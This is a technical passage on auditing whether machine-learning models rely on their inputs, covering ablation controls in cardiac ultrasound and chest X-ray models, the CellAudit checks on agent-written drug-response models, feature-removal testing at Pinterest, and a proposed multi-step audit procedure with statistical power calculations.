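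An attribution map's overlap with the target region can improve without clear evidence that the map reflects the model more accurately. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to classify brain tumours in MRI scans. One version had an added training term that encouraged the map to move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of the map's score inside the tumour outline rose from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both versions. These results come from one dataset and one random seed.

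### Replacing the ventricle and a control region

To measure reliance directly, Han and Kim overwrite the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. The new pixels keep roughly the same local mix of light and dark but destroy the structure. (Zeros would leave a black patch that the model might react to in its own right.) They then do the same to a control region of equal area and compare the two changes in the predicted ejection fraction:

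$$R = \frac{\text{change after replacing the ventricle}}{\text{change after replacing the control region}}$$

The control is necessary because any patch of odd pixels can disturb a network. A ratio of 1 means the ventricle matters no more than another patch of the same size. The ratio was about 2 for model A and 6 for model B, a threefold difference between models whose overlap scores differ by 18 per cent.

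A ratio doesn't show whether two models differ in their response to the ventricle or to the control. Suppose replacing the ventricle moves both models' predictions by 6 points, while replacing the control moves A by 3 points and B by 1. The ratios are again 2 and 6, although both models respond equally to the ventricle. *MedLVR* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, instead measures how much more accuracy falls after masking an expert-marked region than after masking a random region of the same area. For its baseline model, the difference was 4.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 8.1. Differences depend on the scale of the output, however, so it is safest to report the ventricle and control changes as well as their ratio.

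The measured effect of masking a region also depends on where the control mask is placed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out regions of chest X-rays that radiologists had marked as showing a finding. This changed 33.5 per cent of the correct answers from one medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B. A control mask of the same size changed 5.6 per cent when placed in the image corner farthest from the finding, and 15.3 per cent when placed in an anatomically similar area, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. The effect specific to the marked region was 27.9 percentage points with the corner control and 18.2 with the anatomical one. In a heart scan, a control mask on the black background outside the ultrasound beam would probably exaggerate the ventricle's importance in the same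 way.

### Two frames out of 32

An auditor who has outlines of the ventricle for two frames will naturally replace it in those frames. This choice seems well founded because those frames also define the ejection fraction.

Han and Kim tried this on clips of 32 frames and got a ratio of 0.95, meaning that replacing the ventricle changed the prediction slightly less than replacing a control region. An audit that stopped there would have reported that the model ignores the ventricle. When they replaced the ventricle in every frame, the ventricle clearly mattered more than the control.

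The likely reason is redundancy over time. After the two-frame replacement, the other 30 frames still show the ventricle, and some of them show it at almost the same size. Suppose a clip has one frame every 0.04 seconds, and the ventricle takes 0.4 seconds to contract from 120 to 50 ml. If its volume follows half a cosine wave, then one frame away from each extreme the volumes are

$$85 + 35\cos 18^\circ \approx 118.3 \text{ ml}, \qquad 85 - 35\cos 18^\circ \approx 51.7 \text{ ml}$$

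A model that used the largest and smallest volumes still visible would estimate an ejection fraction of 56.3 per cent instead of 58.3. Real volume curves are less regular, but any smooth curve is flat at its highest and lowest points. The annotated frames are therefore among the easiest in the clip to replace with their neighbours.

Other heartbeats in the clip may supply the same information. The clip in this example lasts 1.28 seconds, about one and a half beats at 70 beats a minute, so it will often contain a second full or empty ventricle. *Ultrasound Video Transformers for Cardiac Ejection Fraction Estimation* (2021) reports that a model trained to find the full and empty frames sometimes chose a different heartbeat from the one experts had labelled. The frames between full and empty are also useful. In *Light-weight spatio-temporal graphs for segmentation and ejection fraction prediction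 in cardiac ultrasound* (2022), a model given 16 frames from full to empty did better than one given only the first and last.

For the ratio to fall to 0.95 when only two of the 32 frames are replaced, the ventricle's effect has to shrink much more than the control's. Replacing only a sixteenth of the clip would not explain this by itself, because it would shrink both effects equally. Suppose that replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames moves the prediction by 12 points and replacing the control moves it by 2. If every frame contributed separately and equally, replacing two frames would move the prediction by 0.75 and 0.125 points, and the ratio would still be 6. Redundancy can lower the ratio, because the model recovers the ventricle's size from the remaining frames. Most of the effect that is left comes from odd pixels that appear briefly, and this disturbance may be similar wherever the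 patch is.

An auditor can check this explanation by replacing the ventricle in 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 frames. If redundancy is responsible, the ratio should stay near 1 while enough intact views remain and rise as they run out. Replacing the ventricle in every frame that shows it full, across all beats, should also have a larger effect than replacing it in the same number of mid-contraction frames.

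The transformer's designers had to deal with the same redundancy during training. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on unlabelled videos by hiding parts of each clip and making the network reconstruct them. If the hidden patches differ from frame to frame, the network can often copy the missing content from an adjacent frame, so the method hides the same positions in every frame. With 90 per cent of each clip hidden this way, the network later classified 69.6 per cent of clips correctly on a dataset of actions defined by movement, compared with 68.3 per cent after training with random patches hidden and 61.5 per cent with 14 of 16 whole frames hidden.

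They note that fixed positions work for content that moves little. A beating ventricle changes size, so a mask drawn around the empty ventricle would leave the ventricle's edges visible in the fuller frames. A mask drawn around the full ventricle avoids this, but in the emptier frames it also covers some of the surrounding muscle, so the result reflects both the ventricle and that muscle.

Partial removal can also happen in a single image. In the chest X-ray audit, 176 of the 452 cases came from images where radiologists had marked the same finding in more than one place, and the test masked only one place at a time. For Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, masking changed 29.8 per cent of correct answers overall and 37.6 per cent in cases with a single marked region. This difference would fit with the model using the remaining marked regions when one was masked. But Qwen3-VL-32B showed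 the opposite pattern, at 17.5 per cent overall and 13.3 per cent with a single region. The two sets of cases may also differ in which findings they contain, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of partial removal.

Scoring frames one at a time has the same weakness. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) warns that single-frame rankings can be noisy or unstable when neighbouring frames contain overlapping evidence. Its method instead searches for small sets of frames that are enough to preserve the model's decision, and fills each gap by repeating the last kept frame. This would not remove the ventricle, because the repeated frame still shows it, but it could help test whether the model needs the movement between frames.

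The two-frame result is still correct for the two annotated frames. If a fault corrupted only those frames, the model's estimate would probably change little. But readers may use the overlap score to draw a conclusion about the ventricle throughout the clip, and only replacing the ventricle in every frame can test that conclusion.

### Replacing the region the map highlights

An attribution map can be correct even if the ratio for the ventricle is low, because the model may use another part of the scan and the map may highlight that part. Han and Kim therefore also replace the region that the map highlights. If this changes the prediction while replacing the ventricle does not, the map highlights something the model uses.

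Neither replacement moved the prediction in 62 per cent of cases for model A and 13 per cent for model B. In those model B cases, overlap was still 2.42 times measured chance, so a map can highlight the ventricle fairly well even when neither test detects any reliance on it.

Replacing the two regions one at a time can miss both, as in the toy model where either a promotion or a leaflet was enough. The 62 per cent is therefore better read as the maximum share of cases in which model A uses neither region. Replacing both together would show how far the true share is below 62 per cent.

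Han and Kim next tested whether overlap at least identifies the videos in which the model depends on the ventricle. They used the removal test to label each video as dependent or not, then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well overlap separated the two groups. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen dependent video has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen non-dependent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

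| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of measured chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Change from replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2 | 6 |
| Cases where neither replacement moves the prediction | 62% | 13% |
| Area under the curve for predicting dependence from overlap | 0.52 | 0.67 |

For model A, overlap contains almost no information about which predictions depend on the ventricle. For model B, it gets about two pairs in three right, which is too weak to clear an individual patient's scan. Overlap has some use, since it ranked the two models correctly and a map that pointed at the edge of the scan would have scored near chance, but the size of the overlap is misleading.

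The pattern also appeared in a separate group of children. For model B, neither replacement mattered in 16.5 per cent of cases, and overlap in those cases was again 2.42 times measured chance. The area under the curve was 0.696, compared with 0.666 in adults. Children's hearts differ from adults' in size and rate, so this result helps check that the mismatch does not come from one group of patients. It is a weaker check on the removal method, which was the same for both groups.

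### Repeating the removal test

Because the replacement pixels are sampled, the change in the prediction varies slightly each time the test is run. Han and Kim compared two independent batches of replacements and found a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98. On the usual definition, a reliability of 0.90 means that about a tenth of the variation between cases comes from chance in the measurement.

This matters most when an auditor sorts cases into "dependent" and "not dependent", because noise puts some cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. Random sorting errors also pull the area under the curve towards 0.5, but with reliability this high, these errors are unlikely to be the main reason model A scored only 0.52.

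Earlier removal tests did not always perform so well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used reliability measures from psychological testing, treating each attribution method as a test and each image as a rater scoring it. On a small image classifier, they found that removal-based scores could rank the methods inconsistently from image to image. They did not measure agreement between repeated runs, on the grounds that their attribution methods and model were deterministic. This agreement is worth measuring when the replacement values are random, as in the ultrasound study.

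However, Tomsett and colleagues point out that a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Each repeat of the two-frame test with new pixels would leave the other 30 frames intact, so the ratio could stay near 0.95. High agreement between repeats would then make the wrong conclusion look more secure.

Changing the removal method gives a different kind of check. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) describes a medical question-answering model trained on images with marked regions filled with zeros, so that it would depend on those regions. To test whether the model was only reacting to the zeros, the researchers instead filled the regions with content estimated from the surrounding pixels. The model still responded to the loss of the marked region, while its response to a shifted mask of the same shape and area was close to zero (−0.033). This result covers 381 questions about only 23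 groups of images.

### Position, brightness and the heart wall

Han and Kim's replacement destroys the structure inside the ventricle but keeps its local brightness in place. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, so a model could estimate the ventricle's size from a dark area that grows and shrinks. If the replaced area follows the ventricle's outline from frame to frame, that dark area may still be visible, and the test would count such a model as not using the ventricle. The mask leak in retraining tests was similar, since the shape of the removed region revealed the answer. A mask of constant size would hide the change in area.

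A model could also infer the change in volume without using any pixel inside the outline, because the muscle around the ventricle thickens and moves inwards as the heart contracts. Han and Kim acknowledge this and replace the highlighted region as a partial safeguard, but this helps only if the map highlights the muscle. Model A's low ratio is therefore evidence that its predictions depend little on structure inside the outline, but it does not justify telling a hospital that the model does not use the heart.

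Two models are also too few to show how often models with similar overlap scores differ greatly in reliance. Han and Kim repeated the training with different random seeds for only one of them. The crop-mapping networks relied on different bands after two nearly identical training runs, so part of the threefold difference between A and B could be chance variation in the other model's single run. Training each model several times would show how much of the difference comes from the architectures.

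## Checking whether cell-response models use the inputs they claim

Han and Kim tested the ultrasound models by changing pixels and comparing predictions. An auditor with a model's source code can also check whether an input can affect the output at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, combine the two approaches in a procedure called CellAudit, which they apply to models that predict how cells respond to drugs.

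Language-model agents wrote most of these models. An agent starts from a working predictor, changes its code, trains the new version and uses the score to decide what to try next. Each search produces up to ten candidates. The scores don't show whether a model ignores one of its inputs, and reading every candidate's code by hand soon becomes impractical.

### Good scores without the drug

The main dataset, BBBC047, has 20,081 compound-dose combinations. For each one, a model receives the dose, the compound (2,048 yes-or-no features of its chemical structure) and a *control profile*, the typical measurements of untreated cells on the same laboratory plate. It predicts 701 measurements of the treated cells' appearance and 977 of their gene activity. The test compounds come from chemical families absent from the training data. The score is a single correlation between all the predicted values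 and all the true ones.

A model can score fairly well on this measure without any information about the compound, because some outputs respond more strongly than others to almost any treatment. Models of experiments that alter genes have the same problem. On one such dataset, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.267 for predicting the average training response, compared with 0.076 for GEARS, a neural network designed for the task. *OCCAM* (2026) uses a similar baseline, which adds the average training effect to untreated cells and so makes the same prediction whichever gene was altered. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) summarises a comparison in which deep networks often failed to beat the training average on alterations absent from their training data.

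### Three checks on a claim

CellAudit takes a recorded claim, such as "this model uses the compound", and the lines of code that are supposed to implement it. A program parses those lines and classifies the claim as implemented, contradicted or unresolved. It marks a claim as contradicted if, for example, the cited function doesn't exist, and as unresolved if the code path is only determined at run time.

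The other two checks use the frozen model. Li and colleagues replace each compound with a different one, leaving the control profile and dose unchanged. Where possible, they choose a replacement tested against the same control profile, which is available for about 99 per cent of the BBBC047 test conditions. They repeat this 32 times with different replacements. The change in the predictions measures the model's reliance on the compound, and the rise in error measures the compound's predictive contribution.

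### A high-scoring model that ignores the compound

The best-scoring model for BBBC047 came from CellScientist, an agent system built by some of the same researchers. Li and colleagues trained it five times and got a mean score of 0.3153 on the final test set. A model given only control profiles scored 0.3142. The difference of 0.0011 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.0005 to 0.0027.

Replacing the compound changed none of the predictions in any of the five trained copies. Replacing the control profile lowered the score by 0.2004.

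The table shows several models' scores on an earlier test set and how much those scores fell after each replacement. Each drop is averaged over two cases, one with the other input correct and one with it replaced. HarmonyCell and CellForge are other agent systems that Li and colleagues ran under the same conditions.

| Model | Score | Fall after replacing the compound | Fall after replacing the control profile |
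|---|---|---|---|
| Control profile only | 0.3019 | 0 | 0.2030 |
| Compound only | 0.2159 | 0.0111 | 0 |
| Starting model for all searches | 0.2697 | 0.0118 | 0.1119 |
| CellForge | 0.2727 | 0.0100 | 0.1114 |
| HarmonyCell | 0.2983 | 0.0006 | 0.1866 |
| CellScientist | 0.3035 | 0 | 0.1932 |

The two agent-written models with the highest scores used the compound least, which shows that a search guided only by scores can select a model that does not use one of its inputs. It doesn't show that using the compound lowers the score, because the models also differ in how well they use the control profile.

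The data may also have made control profiles look more useful than they are. Each plate's control wells supply both the control profile and the baseline for the appearance measurements, so chance variation in those wells affects both the input and the target. Li and colleagues therefore split each plate's control wells into two halves, used one for the input and the other for the target, and retrained the models. CellScientist's model scored 0.3193 and the control-only model 0.3185, and replacing the compound still changed nothing.

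### Attention with only one key

The code explains the exact zero. The compound enters CellScientist's model through *attention*, an operation that takes a weighted average of stored values. Each value $v_j$ has a key $k_j$, and its weight depends on how well the key matches a query $q$. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

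The compound supplies the query, so it should determine which values get the most weight. With two keys and match scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If another compound reverses the scores, the weights also reverse and the output changes.

This model has only one key, however, so

$$w_1 = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_1}}{e^{q \cdot k_1}} = 1$$

for every query. The output is always $v_1$, whatever the compound.

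More training can't fix this. The output doesn't depend on the query, so changing the weights that encode the compound has no effect on the error that training minimizes. All five copies therefore have the same defect, unlike the crop-mapping networks, whose reliance on particular bands varied between training runs.

Someone skimming the code could easily miss the problem, because the code contains a compound encoder whose output goes into an attention layer. The code check finds the problem because Li and colleagues programmed the check to recognise one-key attention. But the compound might reach the output by another route, so a blocked path does not prove that the whole model ignores it. The replacement test covers every route at once.

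### Unused or redundant

An auditor who had only the two scores, 0.3153 with the compound and 0.3142 without it, could tell from the small gap that the compound has almost no necessity, but not why. The full model may ignore the compound, or the compound may be redundant, like either copy of the promotion signal. It could be redundant if the laboratory tested similar compounds on the same plates, because the control profile would then identify the plate, and the plate would give some information about the compound.

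Replacing the compound in the trained model's input distinguishes these explanations. If the model used the compound, at least some predictions should change. Saturation can hide a used input in a single case, as in the promotion-or-leaflet model, but it is very unlikely to do so here, because 32 rounds of replacement across the 3,878 conditions in the final test set gave about 124,000 chances for a prediction to change in each trained copy.

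The compound may still contain useful information, and later models did gain a little from it.

### A positive control

A score of zero can also come from a faulty test. If the audit program accidentally replaced each compound with an identical one, every model would appear to ignore compounds. A *positive control* guards against this by running the test on a model known to use the input.

Li and colleagues replaced the compound in the model that receives only the compound. This lowered the model's score by 0.0111 on average, and all five trained copies passed the threshold for compound use, so the test can detect compound use in these data. But the model still scored about 0.205 with the wrong compounds, so most of its score probably comes from the average response.

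This control is easier to pass than a test on a model with several inputs. A copy passes only if its score falls by more than the threshold for nearly all 32 replacements. The threshold depends on how much scores vary between sets of replacements, including runs that also replace the control profile. It therefore tends to be higher for a model that relies heavily on control profiles, while the compound-only model avoids this source of variation. The starting model's score fell slightly more on average, by 0.0118, but none of its five copies passed. Its copies also varied more, which may be part of the reason.

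The positive control was inconclusive on BBBC036, a smaller subset of the same data limited to compounds with known biological activity. The compound-only model's score fell by only 0.0011, and none of the five copies clearly passed or failed. Failing on BBBC036 is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the compound. It is stronger evidence if no prediction changes at all, because that result doesn't depend on the threshold.

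### Using an input without benefiting from it

Li and colleagues also audited 48 candidates from the searches on the two datasets. Replacing the compound changed the predictions of 47 candidates on both held-out test sets. The other candidate had passed the code check, so a working path in the code doesn't guarantee that the trained model uses it. Only 20 of the 48 made reliably smaller errors with the correct compound on both test sets.

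A small simulation by Li and colleagues shows how an input can affect predictions without improving them. An input $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the true response is $bz$ plus noise, and the model predicts $az$. Replacing $z$ with an independent value $z'$ gives

$$\text{reliance} = E\big[(az - az')^2\big] = 2a^2, \qquad \text{contribution} = 2ab$$

The contribution is the error after replacement minus the error before it. These errors are $a^2 + b^2$ and $(a - b)^2$, each plus the same noise variance, so the contribution is $2ab$. With $a = 0.2$, reliance is 0.08 whatever the value of $b$. If $b$ is also 0.2, the contribution is 0.08. If $b$ is 0, the model responds to an irrelevant input and the contribution is 0. If $b$ is −0.2, the model responds in the wrong direction, so using $z$ increases the error and the contribution is −0.08.

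The remaining 27 candidates that changed their predictions may have gained nothing from the compound, or too little for the test to detect. Requiring a clear gain on both test sets is strict, and the BBBC036 test sets have only 411 and 355 conditions.

Running more replacements wouldn't solve this. Li and colleagues simulated datasets in which the true effect was zero and checked how often 95 per cent intervals contained zero. Intervals that reflected only the variation between replacements did so in 15 to 30 per cent of datasets with 32 replacements, and in only 7 to 16 per cent with 128. Extra replacements narrow the interval but add no new compounds, so they can make a chance result look certain. Intervals that treated groups of related cases as the units contained zero in 82 to 98 per cent of datasets with 128 replacements. For the real data, Li and colleagues resampled whole chemical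 families.

### Revising the models

Li and colleagues first had the agents work within a system that builds a working compound path into every candidate. On the final BBBC047 test set, replacing the compound now lowered the score by 0.0074 on average. But although the models used the compound, their mean score was 0.2922, well below the 0.3142 of the control-only model.

A second revision started with a control-only model $g$ and froze it. The agents then designed a correction $h$ that depends on the control profile $c$, compound $p$ and dose $a$:

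$$\hat y = g(c) + \alpha\, h(c, p, a)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agents' feedback included how much the error rose when the compound was replaced. The ten models selected this way had a mean score of 0.3173 on the final test set. This was 0.0028 (interval 0.0002 to 0.0061) above their control-only baseline. Replacing the compound lowered their score by 0.0048.

The improvement is real on this dataset but very small. Replacing the compound raised the mean squared error by 0.00017 (about 0.4 per cent), and none of the ten models passed the threshold for compound use. On the final test set of BBBC036, the revised models scored 0.0020 below the control-only baseline, although the interval for this difference included zero.

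The drop in score after replacing an input can also overstate how much accuracy that input added. In the experiment with split control wells, one revised design scored 0.3210 with the correct compounds and about 0.3177 with the wrong ones, while the control-only model scored 0.3185. Including the correct compounds raised the score by 0.0025 over the control-only model, but replacing them lowered it by about 0.0033. The wrong compounds may have made predictions worse than using no compound information, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

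### Replacements fixed in advance

Li and colleagues fixed the replacement rules before opening the held-out test sets, so they couldn't choose replacements that gave a convenient answer. The results still apply only to those replacements. For example, the main rule can pair a compound with a dose at which nobody tested it.

They therefore repeated the test using only combinations that occur in the data, which was possible for about three-quarters of the conditions. The revised models' score still fell by 0.0040 on the final test set, and CellScientist's original model still showed no change. Even with realistic replacements, the test shows only how a model responds, not whether it has learnt the biological mechanism.

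BBBC047 offers almost no valid replacement doses, because nearly every compound appears at a single dose. Only 14 of the 3,878 conditions in the final test set had an alternative dose for the same compound. Li and colleagues report that the dose claim can't be tested on this dataset, which is more informative than reporting a score of zero.

When inputs share information, a test may need to replace them together. In another experiment, the models predicted the effect of altering two genes together from the genes' identities and the average of the effects measured when each gene was altered alone. That average can reveal which two genes it came from, so replacing only the identities could leave that information in place. Li and colleagues replaced both inputs together, and the CellScientist model's score fell by 0.6280 from 0.9096. The test shows that the model relies strongly on the two inputs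 combined, but not how much it relies on each.

### Training the same designs on new data

A claim that a model uses an input can also fail when the same design is trained on different data. Li and colleagues selected ten designs using the drug dataset LINCS-Pilot1, then trained them from scratch on LKCP, an independently collected dataset. They trained each design five times on each dataset, giving 50 models per dataset. The table shows the group Shapley values of compound and dose, in units of the score, and how many models passed the threshold for using each input.

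| Input | Test set | LINCS: Shapley value | LINCS: models passing | LKCP: Shapley value | LKCP: models passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | First | 0.0175 | 35 of 50 | −0.0001 | 0 of 50 |
| Compound | Second | 0.0126 | 10 of 50 | 0.0033 | 0 of 50 |
| Dose | First | 0.0486 | 50 of 50 | 0.0237 | 50 of 50 |
| Dose | Second | 0.0467 | 50 of 50 | 0.0341 | 50 of 50 |

The dose claim held on both datasets, but the compound claim did not hold on LKCP. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure, because the LKCP models still beat a control-only model by 0.0104 and 0.0211. Support for the compound claim was inconsistent even on LINCS, where 35 models passed on one test set and 10 on the other.

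The LKCP result does not prove that the compound is useless on that dataset. On the second test set, the compound's Shapley value was small, but its interval was above zero. The threshold was about three times as high as on LINCS. LKCP has only 64 groups of compounds, compared with 1,108 chemical families in LINCS, so the models had much less variety to learn from. LKCP also lacks the gene-activity measurements that the LINCS models predicted, and the compound may matter more for those.

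An auditor should therefore repeat the replacement tests whenever someone retrains a model, even if its code is unchanged.

### Giving audit results to the agents

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents write better models when they receive audit results as well as scores. They ran five pairs of searches on sci-Plex, a dataset of gene-activity responses to drugs. With audit results, the mean squared error was 9.6 per cent lower on one held-out test set and 6.1 per cent lower on the other. Compound and dose also contributed more on average.

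With only five pairs, this is weak evidence. The scores improved by 0.0024 (interval −0.0013 to 0.0060) and 0.0015 (interval −0.0005 to 0.0034). Both intervals include zero, but intervals calculated a different way excluded it, so the conclusion depends on the statistical method. The agents with audit results also used about twice as many tokens and received a breakdown of errors by group, so even a clear improvement would not show that the input-use checks caused it.

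## An audit procedure built from these tests

Li and colleagues could tell an unused input from an unhelpful one because they wrote down each claim before choosing tests for it. Sorting the other cases by question also makes them easier to compare. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, for example, Han and Kim (2026) got opposite answers about the heart chamber from two versions of the same test.

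| Case | What the study scored | First result | Test that changed the picture | Question that test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery sales (Kechyn) | Promotions, by summed SHAP scores | Near zero for items almost always on promotion | Revealing the whole group at once | Reliance |
| Monsoon rainfall (Anirudh and colleagues) | Four weather fields, by single hold-outs | Losses of 0.5 to 1.8% | Training on rainfall alone, which gave a 36% higher error | Joint necessity, though the amount of data also changed |
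| Auctions (Kang) | Six feature groups, by single hold-outs | No measurable loss | Shuffling features in the trained network | Predictive contribution |
| Crop mapping (Tahiliani and colleagues) | Ten bands, by Shapley value | A ranking that passed masking tests | Training new networks on the top and bottom five | Usefulness of the bands to a new model |
| Heart ultrasound (Han and Kim) | The ventricle, in 2 of 32 frames | No more effect than a control region | Replacing it in all 32 frames | Reliance |
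| Cell responses (Li and colleagues) | A model that receives the compound, by accuracy | A high score | Replacing the compound in the trained model | Reliance |

Most of the first results were correct answers to a narrower question than the one a reader would have in mind. An audit therefore needs several tests, and the auditor should make the important choices before seeing any scores:

1. State the question.
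2. Define the groups.
3. Remove each group completely from the frozen model, with at least two baselines and a matched control.
4. Remove pairs of groups, and clusters of correlated groups.
5. Compare the results with group Shapley values, and report the spread of the scores as well as their means.
6. Retrain without single groups and without clusters.
7. Repeat the tests over several seeds and on other equally accurate models.
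8. Include one channel known to matter and one known not to.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Complete removal, a second baseline, joint removal, retraining and a second training run each changed a conclusion in at least one published study, so those steps have direct support. The recommendation to define the groups in advance is an inference from how easily scores change with the grouping. Li and colleagues' compound-only model supports including a channel known to matter, while the recommendation to include one known not to matter is based more on ordinary laboratory practice.

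### The question and the groups

A complete audit question specifies the quantity to measure (reliance, predictive contribution or necessity), the cases, the performance measure and the smallest change that would alter the decision.

The choice of performance measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest decides which inputs its recommendation models can do without. They shuffled 189 input groups together in a frozen ranking model, which raised the area under the ROC curve by 3.1 per cent for predicting whether a user opens an image for a closer look and by 2.0 per cent for predicting clicks. But for clicks, the area under the precision–recall curve, which puts more weight on finding rare positive cases, fell by 3.8 per cent. An auditor who used only the ROC curve would have judged all 189 groups removable.

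Fixing the groups in advance prevents an analyst from splitting a strong signal into pieces until each piece scores near zero. The auditor should first trace every place where a data source enters the model. Some inputs enter Pinterest's model in two places. One of them had an average effect of +0.080 per cent in one place and −0.050 per cent in the other, although the data were the same. Arun and colleagues conclude that only the joint effect of such copies is well defined.

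Totals, averages and other derived columns belong in the group as well. In Papillon and Miolane's molecule models, each ring's features were the sum of its atoms' features, so information about a removed atom remained in the ring's features. When they instead trained models with constant bond and ring features, removing parts step by step gave explanations that overlapped better with the atoms known to matter on three of four datasets. Results for explanations based on Shapley values were mixed.

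### Removing whole groups from the trained model

Complete removal means every frame for a video and the whole forecast period for a sales plan. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) compares each forecast with a plan that has no promotions in any future week and sets the price to the item's highest in the last 12 training periods. The promotion's score then includes the dip in sales that often follows it. This design leaves the real sales history in place.

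At least one baseline should represent a meaningful absence, such as no promotion, and another should use realistic values from other cases. If their scores disagree, the auditor should report both. In crop mapping, whether GradientSHAP's ranking beat a random order in the deletion test depended on the baseline.

A matched control measures how much any replacement of the same size disturbs the model. For each video, Han and Kim subtract the control's effect from the ventricle's:

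$$u = |\hat f_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - \hat f| - |\hat f_{\text{control replaced}} - \hat f|$$

The reliability of $u$, averaged over two batches $A$ and $B$ of three random replacements each, is

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)}{\operatorname{Var}\big((A + B)/2\big)}$$

If both batches have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the reliability is $0.9 / 0.95 \approx 0.95$. For columns in a table, a reasonable control is a group with a similar number of columns and similar spread, though none of the six studies tested this choice.

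When ranking groups, it is better to use computing time on more cases than on more shuffles. Arun and colleagues compared one shuffle of 150,000 rows with ten shuffles of 15,000 rows, which take the same number of predictions. The larger sample's ranking matched a ranking from 1.5 million rows more closely, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher. The comparison tested the order of the groups, so it does not show that any one score is accurate.

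### Pairs, clusters and Shapley values

Scores from shuffling one group at a time can poorly predict the effect of shuffling several together. Arun and colleagues chose their 189 groups because shuffling any one of them did not lower the ROC area for closer looks. The single effects add up to a rise of 6.6 per cent, but shuffling all the groups together raised the area by 3.1 per cent. For clicks, the single effects add up to a fall of 10.7 per cent, but shuffling the groups together produced a rise of 2.0 per cent. Selection may explain part of the first gap, because the groups were chosen using the same scores that were then summed. It is unlikely to explain the second gap, where the sign changed.

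Shuffling the groups cumulatively lowered the score at 68 of the 176 steps that changed it, even though the group added at each of those 68 steps had appeared harmless when shuffled alone.

The auditor can choose clusters using correlations and knowledge of the data's sources. Correlations will not reveal saturation, so it is safer to test every pair in the frozen model. With six groups, it makes sense to test all 64 combinations, since this requires only predictions, not training. Pinterest's system loads the model and data once, so it can add a removal test on three million rows in about 41 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a separate run. At 41 seconds per test, 64 combinations would take about 44 minutes, and the 1,024 combinations of ten groups would take about 12 hours.

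Those runs are also enough to compute exact group Shapley values for the frozen model. The auditor should report how much each group's effect varies between combinations, because an average can hide a change of sign. Arun and colleagues added groups in 20 different orders. Of the 176 groups with a positive single-group score, only 53 had a positive effect in every order. The total over all groups was far more precise, with a standard error of 0.008 percentage points, so a precise total does not mean that each group's share is precise.

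Scores also vary between cases, as the promotion ratios did in the grocery study. A histogram or a few percentiles would show the spread, and the auditor can then repeat the removal on the highest-scoring cases.

### Retraining and its cost

Scores from a frozen network cannot replace retraining when an audit tests whether a group is necessary. Papillon and Miolane trained networks on all 64 subsets of six components, with three seeds, in twelve combinations of dataset and settings. They compared the Shapley values from this retraining with those from a briefly trained, frozen network. The rank correlation was 0.23, or 0.32 when they scored the frozen network by accuracy. The two sets of scores were also computed on different data, so freezing may not explain all of the disagreement.

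Training every subset gives the most information, but for six groups and three seeds it takes

$$2^6 \times 3 = 192$$

training runs. Training the full model, all single hold-outs and all pairs takes

$$\left(1 + 6 + \frac{6 \times 5}{2}\right) \times 3 = 22 \times 3 = 66.$$

This is about a third as many, and the reduction grows with the number of groups. For ten groups, the total falls from 3,072 to 168.

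An auditor can retrain even fewer models by choosing which pairs to test after seeing the single hold-out results. *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a model that predicts the difficulty of quiz questions. Removing any one of three signals and retraining did not increase the error, so the researchers tried only the pairs among those three. Two of the pairs raised the root-mean-square error from 0.13 to 0.14, the third lowered it to 0.12, and removing all three signals gave 0.14. Each change is one unit in the last reported digit, so the results illustrate the approach but don't prove that the signals were substitutes. The shortcut suits someone looking for inputs to drop, but it leaves untested any pair that includes a group whose removal alone greatly increases the error.

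If each training run takes days, the frozen tests can narrow the list further. At Pinterest, Arun and colleagues selected three nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 features from a search model with 111, and retrained the model only three times, once without each set. All three new models looked as good as the original in offline tests. But retraining on stored data cannot show how users will behave, and in an experiment on live traffic, the largest removal worsened a secondary measure. Pinterest launched the 48-feature removal instead.

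### How small a difference the audit can detect

Retrained models vary by chance, and this limits what a hold-out can show. Suppose that runs of the same design have a standard deviation of 0.004, as Tahiliani and colleagues found for crop mapping, and that each arm of a comparison has five runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.004 \times \sqrt{\tfrac15 + \tfrac15} \approx 0.0025$$

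In a two-sided t test with eight degrees of freedom, an observed difference must be at least 2.31 standard errors, or about 0.006, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test would miss a true difference of 0.006 about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.008 for the test to detect it in four audits out of five.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs. The third column is for an exact permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least as large. The last column is for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.008.

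| Runs per arm | Smallest significant difference (t test) | Smallest possible p-value (exact permutation test) | Largest observed difference that still counts as equivalent |
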